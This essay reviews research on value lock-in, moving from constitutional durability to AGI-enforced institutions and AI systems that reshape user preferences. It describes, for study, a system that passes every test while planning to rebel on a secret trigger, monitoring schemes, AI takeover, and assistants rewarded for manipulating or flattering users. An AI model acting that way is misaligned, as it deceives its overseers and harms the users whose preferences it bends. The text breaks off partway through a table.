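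Ginsburg and Melton (2014) argue in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* that detail can help a constitution last, because detailed terms are clearer in a crisis and because promising something definite to powerful groups gives them a stake in the constitution's survival. Norway's constitution of May 1814 had 7,424 words in English translation, more than all but three of the 37 national constitutions written by then. It devoted 19 of its 110 articles to royal succession and regency, which people might otherwise fight over.

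They also suggest that a detailed text is a sign that its drafters trusted one another enough to agree on the details. If that trust is the main reason detailed texts last, drafters who distrust one another would gain little by adding detail.

Flexibility helps for a different reason. Elkins and his colleagues assume that leaders sometimes want more power than the constitution allows, especially during a war or other crisis. A leader may use the proper procedure if the constitution is easy to amend, but has more reason to suspend or replace it if it isn't. In Norway, one parliament proposes an amendment, and the parliament formed after the next election must approve it by a two-thirds majority. Norwegian scholars have counted 316 amendments, made in 67 years.

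The American constitution, the oldest, doesn't fit this pattern. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) quotes Ginsburg and Melton's description of it as "not particularly detailed" and "exceedingly hard to change". But Elkins and colleagues point out that Supreme Court judges have supplied many of the missing details. Vague words can evidently last a long time when an institution keeps deciding what they mean, though their meaning may then change with the judges.

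A constitution's lifespan is also a poor measure of its fidelity to the original text. Elkins and his colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features. The correlation between a constitution's features before and after a year with amendments was 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Between a new constitution and the one it replaced, it was only 0.53. But small changes add up. If every year of amendments had the same effect, and later changes neither reversed nor reinforced earlier ones, the correlation with the original after *n* such years would be about 0.98^*n*. It would fall to the level of a typical replacement after about 31 years of amendments, and to about 0.26 after the 67 years in which Norway amended its constitution.

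That is only an illustration, since many of Norway's amendments may have been minor. But a constitution can last longer than any other and still end up less like the original than a replacement would have been. Flexible constitutions survive partly because people can change their details, so the finding that detailed constitutions last longer doesn't show that the details last.

Norway's founders allowed amendments to change particular provisions of the constitution, but not to "alter the spirit of the Constitution". Since then, Norwegians have turned a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary system, given women the vote, lifted the ban on Jews entering the country, and largely separated the church from the state. If the spirit of 1814 was that power comes from the people, who elected their own king that year, these changes seem to have developed it. If it was the spirit of a Lutheran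 kingdom, much of it has gone. The clause doesn't specify which spirit it protects, so founders who cared most about keeping the kingdom Lutheran would have done better to write that into the clause.

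## Could advanced AI hold one set of values fixed for millions of years?

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, argues that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future institution could keep consulting something like its original drafters for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. By the time Norwegians gave women the vote, nobody could ask the drafters of their 1814 constitution whether this altered its spirit.

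Some researchers claim that people could use AGI to build an institution that faithfully pursued almost any values they gave it. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up and armed the institution, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. Riedel (2021) had already argued in *Value lock-in notes* that a stable AGI with goals could fix those goals permanently.

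The paper claims that this is feasible but says little about how likely it is. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change, even if they could.

The argument has four steps, and the paper is more confident about some than others.

| Step | What it requires | How confident Finnveden and colleagues are |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a detailed value | A record that survives without errors | The argument seems solid |
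| Building systems that pursue it | AI systems whose goals match the value closely enough | Likely to be achievable, given enough time and investment |
| Interpreting it in new cases | Systems that can learn without drifting | More likely than not, an institution could remove nearly all internal drift |
| Preventing outside disruption | Enough power to survive disasters and suppress rivals | The argument seems solid if the institution is already dominant and meets no aliens |

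They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by ceasing to change at all. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

### What a stored mind adds to a text

Unlike a text, a stored mind could answer questions that its makers never thought to cover. If a constitution gives each citizen one vote and doctors later learn to copy minds, the stored mind could hear about the technology, ask questions and decide whether each copy gets a vote.

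One way to store a mind would be to emulate a drafter's brain by running a computer model detailed enough to think as she did. But the emulation would also have her other wishes. If the institution ran a thousand copies, each might want happiness for itself, and the copies could conflict. Finnveden and colleagues therefore focus more on minds designed for the job, which they also expect to arrive sooner. Such a mind could spend years questioning the drafters about borderline cases, and store enough information about the drafters to predict what they would have said about other cases.

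This narrows the gap between vague and precise preservation, because founders could write "protect democracy" and leave a mind to decide what that requires in each case. But those decisions may not have been part of the founders' value. If someone had stored the mind of Armstrong's Yugoslav communist in 1985 and asked it in 1991 whether to side with Croatia or Yugoslavia, it would have given an answer, but it would have been deciding the question for the first time. Another copy that heard the news in a different order might have chosen the other side.

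### Outvoting the errors

Computers store information as ones and zeros, so a damaged digit is simply wrong, and good copies can outvote it. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

With five copies, at least three have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about 0.001%.

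Even a small chance of error adds up over a million years, so someone has to keep repairing the copies. In the table, each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong every year, and a yearly check restores all the copies to the version most of them share.

| Number of copies | Chance that the majority is wrong at one check | Chance of losing the digit within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | Almost 100% |
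| 5 | 0.001% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 29% |
| 11 | 0.00000004% | 0.04% |

Adding a little more storage makes the record much safer. With 27 copies, a record of a trillion digits would have about a 99.8% chance of lasting a million years without an error, and ordinary hardware is far more reliable than assumed here.

The same method can protect a mind while it thinks. An institution can run each step of a computation on several machines and pass on the most common result. The extra hardware for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles it.

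All of this assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor could destroy every copy in one computer, so the institution would have to spread them around the world. If an event that ruined all the copies at once had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the record would almost certainly not last a million years, however many copies it had. Finnveden and colleagues think only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could ruin them all at once.

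### One imperfect handover

Founders would also need AI systems motivated to carry out the stored value. The paper accepts that nobody yet knows how to ensure this, and that people can currently predict and control one another better than they can advanced AI.

The paper still argues that AI could eventually carry out a person's wishes more faithfully than human trustees. Mrs Buck's trustees had their own ideas about who needed her money, whereas designers might build an AI system whose only aim is to carry out such wishes. The designers could test the system in many simulated emergencies and perhaps inspect its reasoning directly.

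Holding a value fixed also requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The AI system needn't be more intelligent than people or keep up with rival systems, which a dominant institution could ban. Without rivals, its makers could use methods too slow and expensive for a company racing its competitors.

The AI's goal also does not have to match its founders' goal exactly. Suppose the founders can either hand over once to an AI system that has a 90% chance of keeping their value, or rely on successive human generations that each have a 99% chance of passing it on. People do better at first, but the chance that they have kept the value falls below 90% by the eleventh generation and to 37% after a hundred.

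How close the match must be depends on the value. A system that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction can misjudge some borderline cases and still do its job. A system that decides how to use most of the world's resources may be more like the railway controller described by Cross and colleagues, which agreed with people about three of four outcomes but crashed the trains. People can also notice and correct mistakes inherited from earlier generations, while a system built never to change would preserve them.

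Finnveden and colleagues think that if nobody solves the problem, AI systems with unintended goals will probably end up in charge and ordinary human politics won't continue.

### When every copy learns the same thing

Error correction protects a computation from hardware faults, but not from changes that the computation itself produces. Eleven copies of a system built to protect democracy might all read the same argument for suspending elections until voters are better educated, and all find it convincing. The hardware would have worked perfectly, so a vote among the copies would unanimously confirm the new view.

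How easily learning changes a system's values depends on how the system stores them. If it keeps its goal in a separate file and consults the file before acting, it can learn about the world without altering the goal, and error correction can protect the file. It could still lose track of what the file's words refer to. People's values, by contrast, seem to consist of many intuitions, habits and rules of thumb spread throughout the mind, so almost any experience might change them.

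Liu and colleagues found that language models can absorb political leanings from training material that contains no explicit questions of opinion. This suggests that the values of today's models aren't stored in one well-protected place. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the same may be true of AGI.

The paper replies that an institution can be more stable than the systems within it. The institution could keep an unused copy of the original mind and start it afresh for each important decision, telling it only what it needed to know. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret what they wrote. The institution could often reset systems with routine jobs to a tested state. A research system that had to think about one subject for years would need approval for each new design from copies that had spent much less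 time on the subject. If drift were random, copies with slightly different histories would disagree, and the majority could overrule the ones that had drifted.

Tests may still miss a system that is waiting for something its testers can't produce. Anyone can multiply two large primes to check their product, but if the product is large enough, nobody can work out the primes from it. A system that planned to rebel only when it saw those primes would pass every test. The institution could supervise its systems closely whenever an unprecedented input like this appeared, or look for the plan in their internal computations if it had good enough tools for reading them.

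Some of these methods might seriously harm AI systems if they have morally important interests. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also ask what unscrupulous people could do.

### Three signs of drift

A system that enforces a constitution will judge cases differently as it learns more, and some of those changes will be improvements. The paper gives three reasons to suspect that a better-informed version has drifted:

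- Its wishes contradict the original values so clearly that any sensible listener would recognise the contradiction.
- A less-informed version hears a short but faithful summary of those wishes, and is confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken.
- Its judgement depends on things that it agrees shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

The first works well when the original value is clear. If founders wrote that voters must be able to remove their government, a system that now favours a president for life has drifted. The first helps much less with a phrase like "the spirit of the Constitution", because very little clearly contradicts it.

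Comparing a system with its less-informed self catches more drift, but it can mistake learning for drift. A doctor from 1900 who heard that surgeons had stopped a patient's heart and cut it out would be confident they had killed the patient. That summary is accurate, but it omits that the surgeons transplanted a new heart. Finnveden and colleagues concede that it is easy to make a good decision sound terrible by leaving something out. They suggest a strict definition of a "faithful" summary, or a very high bar before the less-informed version may object.

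The more information a supervising AI receives, the more it resembles the version it is meant to check, and a bad argument that persuaded one may persuade the other. An institution could show each supervisor only a small part of the reasoning, or use tools that detect a change of goals without revealing the argument behind it. Such tools would not show whether the change was a mistake.

The third test, in which many copies read the same arguments in different orders, would reveal disagreements like the one between the Marin trustee's two successors. They read the same essays in different orders and disagreed, although neither had abandoned her value. The test would miss an argument that exploited a flaw shared by every copy, because all of them would accept it in any order.

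The signs are useful for finding disagreements that deserve attention, but they don't reliably separate drift from learning. Drift is a change that the earlier agent would not endorse, and the doctor's case shows that "would not endorse" can mean two things. He would condemn the operation on first hearing of it but might approve once he understood it. An institution has to decide which reaction counts, and the value it is trying to preserve may not settle that.

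### Stability through stagnation

An institution that couldn't distinguish drift from learning could avoid drift by limiting learning. If an argument kept dividing its AI systems, or kept persuading them of things their earlier versions rejected, it could build weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it from the others. If it then faced a decision that depended on the argument, it could choose an option that was safe but not the best. It could also stop its systems from doing philosophy or, if it had enough power, stop everyone. Values that would not survive scrutiny might then last indefinitely because nobody examined them.

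Finnveden and colleagues doubt that technological progress alone would cause much drift. Heart surgery and contraception give some reason to disagree, since each forced people to decide which part of an old value they cared about. An institution would have to halt technological change and all other social change to avoid ever facing a case it hadn't already considered. If it did so too soon, it couldn't leave Earth before the expanding sun ended life here in a few billion years.

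The paper's case that advanced AI could hold values fixed for millions of years on Earth depends partly on this option, so the case is weaker for a society that wants to keep its values and go on learning.

Stagnation would violate some values. For example, a society committed to following the best arguments wherever they led would break that commitment if it banned some of them. If all such societies eventually reached similar conclusions, as some moral realists expect, then societies that kept thinking could not be fixed on many different sets of values. The paper concedes that its claim would then apply only to societies that refused to investigate certain questions.

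### Keeping everyone else out

Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could remove the causes that ended past attempts to make values last. AI officials wouldn't die or lose faith, and no foreign power could defeat an institution that already dominated the world. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever", but after his death the old religion gradually returned and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war.

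The paper assumes this dominance and argues that natural disasters would then pose little threat. The worst of them endanger civilisation mainly by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight for a few years, and an AI civilisation could prepare other energy sources.

Rebels would be easy to watch, because there would probably be far more AI systems than people. Assigning a separate human-level AI system to watch each person would use only a small part of the economy. The institution might need to do much less, mainly stopping people from acquiring very destructive weapons or founding rival societies in space. Cybersecurity is the biggest uncertainty, because a single hack might do more damage under one central power than in a divided world.

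A dominant institution could also fail to uphold its values without facing an enemy. Suppose it values staying in power, obeying a certain population, and not interfering with what those people believe. If a new technology leads the population to want a different government, the institution can't satisfy all three values, even if it is perfectly loyal to them.

Aliens are the main exception, since they might already be the stronger civilisation when the two met. That meeting is probably billions of years away, according to the models that Finnveden and colleagues cite. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space would put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. Any institution that controlled its own cluster of galaxies by then would never meet another outsider.

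### MacAskill's one-third

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill asks whether events this century could shape the very distant future other than by causing human extinction. He accepts the argument for AI-enforced institutions and adds that two countries could enforce a treaty the same way, provided each could verify the other's AI systems.

Other technologies might also fix values. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. A dictator who could design his subjects to support him sincerely wouldn't need to spy on them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation could end it by designing its successors to share its morals. People might also edit their own minds. Someone could give himself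 an unshakeable wish to obey a religious teacher, and a wish to keep that wish.

Some of the usual causes of upheaval might disappear. Once people had discovered every important technology, new inventions could no longer upset the existing order. A world government would have no foreign rivals. If star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever got them first could keep them. An early auction of star systems could then give the richest bidders a lasting share of the universe.

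A government could build permanent control in stages. MacAskill imagines one that can very probably hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. After seventeen such periods, it would have lasted more than a million years. If each period had a 95% chance of success, its chance of getting that far would be about 42%. A government that could secure only ten years at a time would need 100,000 successes in a row to last a million years. Even with a 99.99% chance each time, it would have less than one chance in 20,000. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether control becomes easier to extend.

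MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possibilities spread around their average. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, each possibility is 50 away from the average of 50, so the variance is 50², or 2,500. A fall of one-third would reduce it to about 1,667.

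The estimate is not the same as a one-in-three chance of lock-in, because events could reduce the variance by that much in different ways. They might have a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely, and otherwise settle nothing. Or they might be certain to change the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21, in one direction or the other, but leave the outcome open.

It is also a personal judgement, and MacAskill says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. Much depends on how soon AI transforms technology. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, he gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion (a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI) will start within ten years.

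### Would competition ever end?

A reader of that summary asked what would happen if several AI institutions with conflicting values all lasted. The institutions might fight until one wiped out another, and natural selection would then determine which values survived.

The writer Holden Karnofsky has a similar doubt in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He has argued that this could be the most important century for humanity, and he considers lock-in one of the two weakest points in his case. He thinks technology could remove most of the things that have kept societies changing, such as ageing, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to monitor their people. But it seems less likely to end competition between societies, because governments with advanced AI could still attack one another.

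Like Assadi, he thinks that agreement between the major powers or an advantage for defenders might end competition anyway. A head start might also end it, since a country that developed advanced AI a few months early could gain the equivalent of several centuries' technological lead over its rivals. These are all plausible, but they are guesses about politics and weapons that don't yet exist.

The objection is more serious for MacAskill, who thinks lasting control is fairly likely to begin this century, than for Finnveden and colleagues, who claim only that a dominant institution, if one arose, could keep its values.

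Even endless competition might have a predictable result. Karnofsky cites a critique on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, which argues that the population would grow until nearly everyone had to work almost constantly to survive. The most ambitious and aggressive beings might then take over most of the galaxy. That could count as lock-in as defined in *AGI and Lock-in*, because far fewer futures would remain likely. But it wouldn't preserve anyone's chosen values, and influence drift alone could cause it.

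Karnofsky still takes lock-in seriously, though he is "far from confident" in his reasoning. One of his arguments is that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society must keep rejecting it to stay open to change but may never decide again after choosing it once. If the chance of entering a permanent state were one in a thousand per century, the chance of entering one within a million years would be about 99.995%.

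This assumes that the state is permanent. If such states usually collapsed after ten thousand years, societies would enter and leave them many times. People might also find ways to make the risk smaller each century. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society that had made every such state permanently unlikely would already have stabilized at least one of its own features.

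## What happens when AI systems change the preferences they serve?

A society could also get stuck with one set of values without anyone building an institution to protect them. AI assistants and recommender systems learn what a person wants from what she clicks, says and asks for. Their responses affect what she wants next, and they learn from that too. A music service that plays ten more sad songs to someone who liked one may be creating part of the taste it records.

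Experiments support the claim that AI can change what people think. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites one in which short conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. In another, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. These experiments measured beliefs and opinions, so they don't show that anyone's lasting standards changed.

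### Alice's two weeks

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant has to choose whether to obey the earlier or the later Alice. The wife of Parfit's Russian faces much the same choice, but the assistant, unlike her, may itself have caused the change of mind.

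An example with invented numbers shows why it might. Suppose that each week the assistant can either encourage healthy meals or soothe Alice's worries and order fast food. While she is worried, she rates a week of encouragement at 6 and a week of fast food at 3. One week of soothing relaxes her, and she then rates encouragement at 2 and fast food at 10.

| What the assistant does in both weeks | Total of Alice's ratings at the time | Total if worried Alice rated both weeks | Total if relaxed Alice rated both weeks |
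|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages healthy meals | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Soothes her and orders fast food | 3 + 10 = 13 | 6 | 20 |

A system rewarded for Alice's satisfaction at the time will do best by soothing her. Soothing her loses 3 points in the first week but gains 4 in the second, because Alice is easier to please when she is relaxed. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever plan scores highest.

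If the assistant looked only one week ahead, it would encourage her, since 6 is more than 3. The further ahead it plans, the more it gains from changing her. Even if the first week of soothing lost 40 points, ten relaxed weeks would make up for it. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a system can permanently move someone from one set of preferences to another. If the new preferences allow higher average ratings, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

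### Which Alice should count?

In the usual mathematical model of an AI system that learns from rewards, one fixed function gives the reward for each action. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind. An action can now change θ as well as the outside world. The system's total score is

Σ R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), summed over the steps

where *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the action and *s*′ is the state that follows. The designer still has to decide which θ to use at each step, and the mathematics doesn't supply an answer.

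Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to using the person's state of mind at each moment, which is how the assistant came to soothe Alice. Chatbot developers usually train on people's judgements of finished answers, which is closer to using the person's state of mind at the end. That can be worse, because a system can win approval by flattering the judge or hiding information. In Alice's case it would favour soothing even over a single week, because Alice would be relaxed by the time she judged the week and would give it a 10.

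Using the state of mind at the start seems safer and would protect Alice's diet. But Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, though he would want more of them if he came to believe them. If he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him and try to revive his interest if he ever loses it. Retraining it on his latest preferences may not help, because by then he will ask for more of them.

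Serving someone's initial preferences can even lead him to reject them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike being one once he became one. A system that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. A system that never plans ahead will leave Alice worried, but it may also serve clickbait, which people click on and later resent. Another option is to privilege one set of preferences, as they read Yudkowsky's proposal as doing, but someone has to choose that set. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, it allows only doing nothing.

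The ratings also can't show whether an influence was good, because they leave out how a person changed. Ammann's two jazz lovers, Daniel and the cult member Elsa, could have the same ratings. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count. Later researchers have extended the problem from one user to whole populations and looked for limits on influence instead of a perfect objective.

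### Echoes that grow

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* begins with a group of people who each receive noisy evidence about some quantity and all consult the same AI system. They tell the system what they believe, and it reports their combined belief back to them. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already reflects her own evidence, so she counts that evidence twice. The system then includes her new, more confident belief in what it reports to the others.

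Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the system gives each person's belief compared with its own, and *h* the weight each person gives the system's. Every time old evidence travels from the people to the system and back, its weight is multiplied by

*k* = *n* × *a* × *h*

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, *k* is 0.81. After ten circuits, the echo of an early observation shrinks to about 12% of its original strength, so new evidence can easily outweigh it. With both weights at 0.11, *k* is 1.21, and the echo grows to 6.7 times its original strength after ten circuits. Early accidents then outweigh anything people learn later. The researchers prove that the group is certain to reach the truth if *k* is at most 1 and certain to miss it otherwise.

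The proof doesn't show how far from the truth the group will end up. The threshold is also harder to cross than it looks, because people and systems may give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the system averaged everyone's beliefs, *a* would be 1/*n* and *k* would equal *h*, so the echo would grow only if people trusted the system more than their own evidence. The model is also about facts, whereas people who disagree about a value may have no new measurements to correct them. That could make the echo worse or mean that the model doesn't apply.

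For a more lifelike test, the researchers had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, play 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people took opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline would be good for the young. In each round, the authority read all the opinions and announced its own, and the people revised theirs. Opinions on one topic started balanced around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and finished near 0.9 after 200 rounds. On every topic, opinions ended close together, near one extreme or the other.

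This result is strange if the authority only averaged opinions, because the average of balanced opinions lies in the middle. The language model's own leanings may have skewed it. One model played every part, its instructions set how much the simulated people trusted the authority, and none of them encountered new evidence, so the simulation shows more about how such a loop could run than about how real people would behave in one.

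### A year of ChatGPT conversations

The researchers also looked for the loop in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is 1 when all the concepts are unrelated and 0 when they are identical.

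If the loop makes people's ideas more alike, diversity should fall over time. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The researchers then checked the three dates when the site switched to a new model version, since each version had learned from newer human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three. The other measures mostly agreed, but much less clearly for the last GPT-3.5 switch.

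These changes might have occurred because different people were using the site. To check, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person with themselves over time. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after the updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

Looking for a sudden change of trend helps rule out gradual causes, such as a slow shift in who uses chatbots, but not other changes that happened on the same day. A new version may differ in abilities or style, and people may bring it different tasks. To show that learning from users caused the drop, one would need a comparison with an update that had not learned from them. The researchers also had to assume that WildChat's conversations resembled the ones OpenAI used for training.

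The measure also tracks what people write about, which is different from what they value. Two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate will use many of the same concepts, so messages could become more alike without their writers' values getting any closer. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure why diversity dropped. They suggest that AI companies are well placed to find out, because they can give different users different versions at random.

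### An assistant with a long memory

Three Google DeepMind researchers studied a different loop in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Everyone in their model has a personal assistant. A list of numbers V represents a user's values, a second list M is her assistant's record of them, and a third list E represents the values that would suit her circumstances best. Most of their simulations used 1,000 users and 60 numbers in each list. At every step:

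- The assistant moves its record M a fraction λ of the way towards the user's values V.
- The user moves a fraction α of the way towards the record, because the assistant influences her.
- She moves a fraction *w* of the way towards E, as she learns from experience.
- She also moves towards the average of her neighbours' values, and changes slightly at random.

The researchers call α "alignment strength", but in the model it measures the assistant's influence over its user.

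Suppose her circumstances change steadily by an amount *v* per step, and leave out neighbours and random changes. Once everything is moving at the same speed, the assistant's record is *v*/λ behind the user, so its influence drags her back by α*v*/λ at each step. Experience has to overcome this drag as well as keep her moving. She therefore falls behind her circumstances by *v*(1 + α/λ)/*w*, or in steps:

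(1 + α/λ)/*w*

| Assistant's influence, α | Speed at which it updates its record, λ | How far the user lags, with *w* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 steps |

She may not notice the problem. In the model, people stop using an assistant if its record differs too much from their values, but that difference is *v*/λ no matter how strongly the assistant influences them. With the other quantities at their default settings, a user who lagged by 120 steps would still rely on her assistant 99.8% of the time. The researchers call this a trust trap, and flattery makes it harder to escape because it hides even the small difference that remains.

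The loop can also slow change in society as a whole. Suppose that institutions respond to what people value, so that E moves a fraction of the way towards the population's average values at each step. If that fraction is also 0.05, circumstances change at half the speed they would without this response, even if there are no assistants. With α and λ both at 0.1, the speed falls to a third of what it would be without the response, and raising α to 0.5 reduces it to a seventh.

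After a sudden large change in circumstances, simulated users with α at 0.5 stayed far behind for the rest of a 150-step run, while those with α at 0.1 recovered quickly. The researchers describe the first group as trapped in value lock-in. But under the model's equations, a user eventually catches up if her circumstances stop changing, because her assistant's record gradually follows her. Such slow adjustment doesn't meet Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in. If developers gave every assistant the same fixed principles, however, the pull towards those principles would never fade.

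The model's biggest assumption is that E is where people ought to go. The researchers concede that they can't distinguish useful adaptation from harmful drift. If people began to benefit from ignoring human rights, an assistant that held its users back would be protecting them. The researchers' remedy is to reduce an assistant's influence and speed up its learning when its user falls behind. This has the same problem, because the assistant would need to know which values suit the times, and nobody can measure that.

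### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment*, a January 2026 workshop paper, starts from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want. It cites research suggesting that people hold several layers of preference at once, from passing urges to lasting values. The research also suggests that these preferences change over time and that people partly construct them by interacting with others and with the tools they use. The paper proposes that an AI system should try to improve a user's well-being, which it can only estimate, within limits on how it may change the user.

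There are five of these limits. One caps the amount and speed of the system's influence, as in the comparison with a human tutor. The others require that the system:

- doesn't set her short-term wants persistently against her deeper commitments;
- leads to a course of events that she still endorses at the end;
- doesn't increase the factual errors that shape her preferences;
- keeps more of her options open when it is less sure what she wants.

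These safeguards work unevenly in Alice's case. Relaxed Alice endorses what happened, and she no longer feels torn between fast food and her health. If the assistant had told her that fast food was harmless, it would have broken the rule about errors. But perhaps she knows the risks as well as ever and has just stopped minding. In that case the main safeguard would be the cap on influence, and whether it protected her would depend on where someone had set it.

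The paper doesn't settle what those levels should be, or how to measure changes in preferences that a system can only infer. It also notes that comparing users with people left alone is a poor standard when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Its criticism of Carroll's cautious objective is fair, since a rule that usually recommends doing nothing isn't much help to a tutor or therapist. But the limits it proposes are a list of things to measure, and nobody has yet tested them on a working system.

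### Changes that everyone approves of

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, has almost the opposite worry from the DeepMind researchers. He imagines a superintelligent AI that really wants whatever humans want, in a world where persuasion, genetic engineering and brain implants make it easy to change what humans want. He compares this to a self-driving car programmed to go wherever the weather vane mounted on it points. The car's own movement would help to turn the vane. Omohundro's argument about protected goals doesn't help, because this AI never gives up its goal of serving human values, whatever they are at the time.

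The first changes might be ones that most people would welcome, such as removing the tendency to dehumanise outsiders. A later generation might decide to remove grief, and the next might remove the attachments that cause it. Each generation could approve of the next step after careful thought, while the people who took the first step would be horrified by the last. We can approve of our children's values, and they can approve of their own children's, without our approving of our grandchildren's.

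Dearnaley suspects that human values would drift much as they do in the random-step model, but in perhaps a billion dimensions, so they would almost never return to where they started. They might eventually reach a state that resisted further change, and lock-in would then preserve values nobody had originally wanted. He calls the drifting path a hunch, and his personal estimate of the chance of losing human values in some such way is roughly 50%.

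One objection is that values change for reasons, such as inconsistencies or economic pressure, and should settle once those reasons are gone. That seems optimistic, because people also copy whoever has high status, and fashions keep changing.

A stronger reply is that a well-aligned superintelligence would foresee the danger, know that today's people don't want this future, and look for a way to avoid it. At the very least, it could cure diseases, stop anyone from building another superintelligence, and then switch itself off. Dearnaley answers that his AI serves the people alive at each stage, and they want the next change. Putting the first generation's wishes above theirs would look like value lock-in.

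The disagreement is about what "well-aligned" means. *Static vs dynamic alignment* distinguishes a system that serves what people wanted when it was trained from one that serves what they currently want. It concludes that developers will probably produce the first kind, although the second would be better. The second kind has no reason to prevent a change that its current users endorse, so the reply to Dearnaley works only if the system gives some lasting weight to what earlier people wanted for the future.

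### What decides between stagnation and runaway change?

A small addition to the DeepMind model can turn stagnation into runaway change. In the original, the assistant pulls its user towards its record of her values. Suppose instead that it pulls her towards a point slightly beyond the record, a distance *b* in the direction of preferences that are easier to satisfy. Leave out her own experience for now. She and the record will then move together at a speed of

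α*b*/(1 + α/λ) per step

If *b* is 0, she stays where she is. If α, λ and *b* are all 0.1, she moves only 0.005 per step, but that adds up to 5 units after 1,000 steps, and the drift has no limit. If *b* pointed in a new direction at each step, as fashions might, she would wander instead.

An assistant that learns faster reduces stagnation but speeds up runaway change. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the user's lag from 40 steps to 24, but in the runaway case it raises the speed at which her preferences change from 0.005 to about 0.008 per step. An up-to-date assistant is therefore safer only if it isn't also pushing her preferences in some direction. A stronger influence α makes both problems worse, and so would technology that made people easier to change.

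Something outside the loop can limit how far Alice moves. If experience pulls her a twentieth of the way towards fixed circumstances at each step, she stops after moving α*b*/*w*, or 0.2 units. New evidence has a similar role in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, as long as the echoes don't outweigh it. For Alice, the outside influence might be a blood test, because her assistant can't improve the result by changing how she feels about it, though the test will help her only if she still cares about the result.

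## What should institutions fix, and what should they leave open?

Suppose the world's governments are negotiating a treaty on who may settle other star systems. They don't know what people will want from the stars in a thousand years, but some of what they allow now may be impossible to undo. They could fix at least four kinds of thing.

The treaty could fix an *outcome*. In a 2018 interview quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill floated giving everyone alive an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and then letting them trade. The treaty could instead fix a *prohibition*. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, suggests a clause that bars travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, or allows it only for science. Another possibility is a *procedure*, such as an elected assembly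 that rules on every claim. Or the treaty could fix only *the ability to revise*, by allowing any rule as long as it lapses after twenty years unless governments renew it.

| What the treaty fixes | What it protects | What it rules out | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
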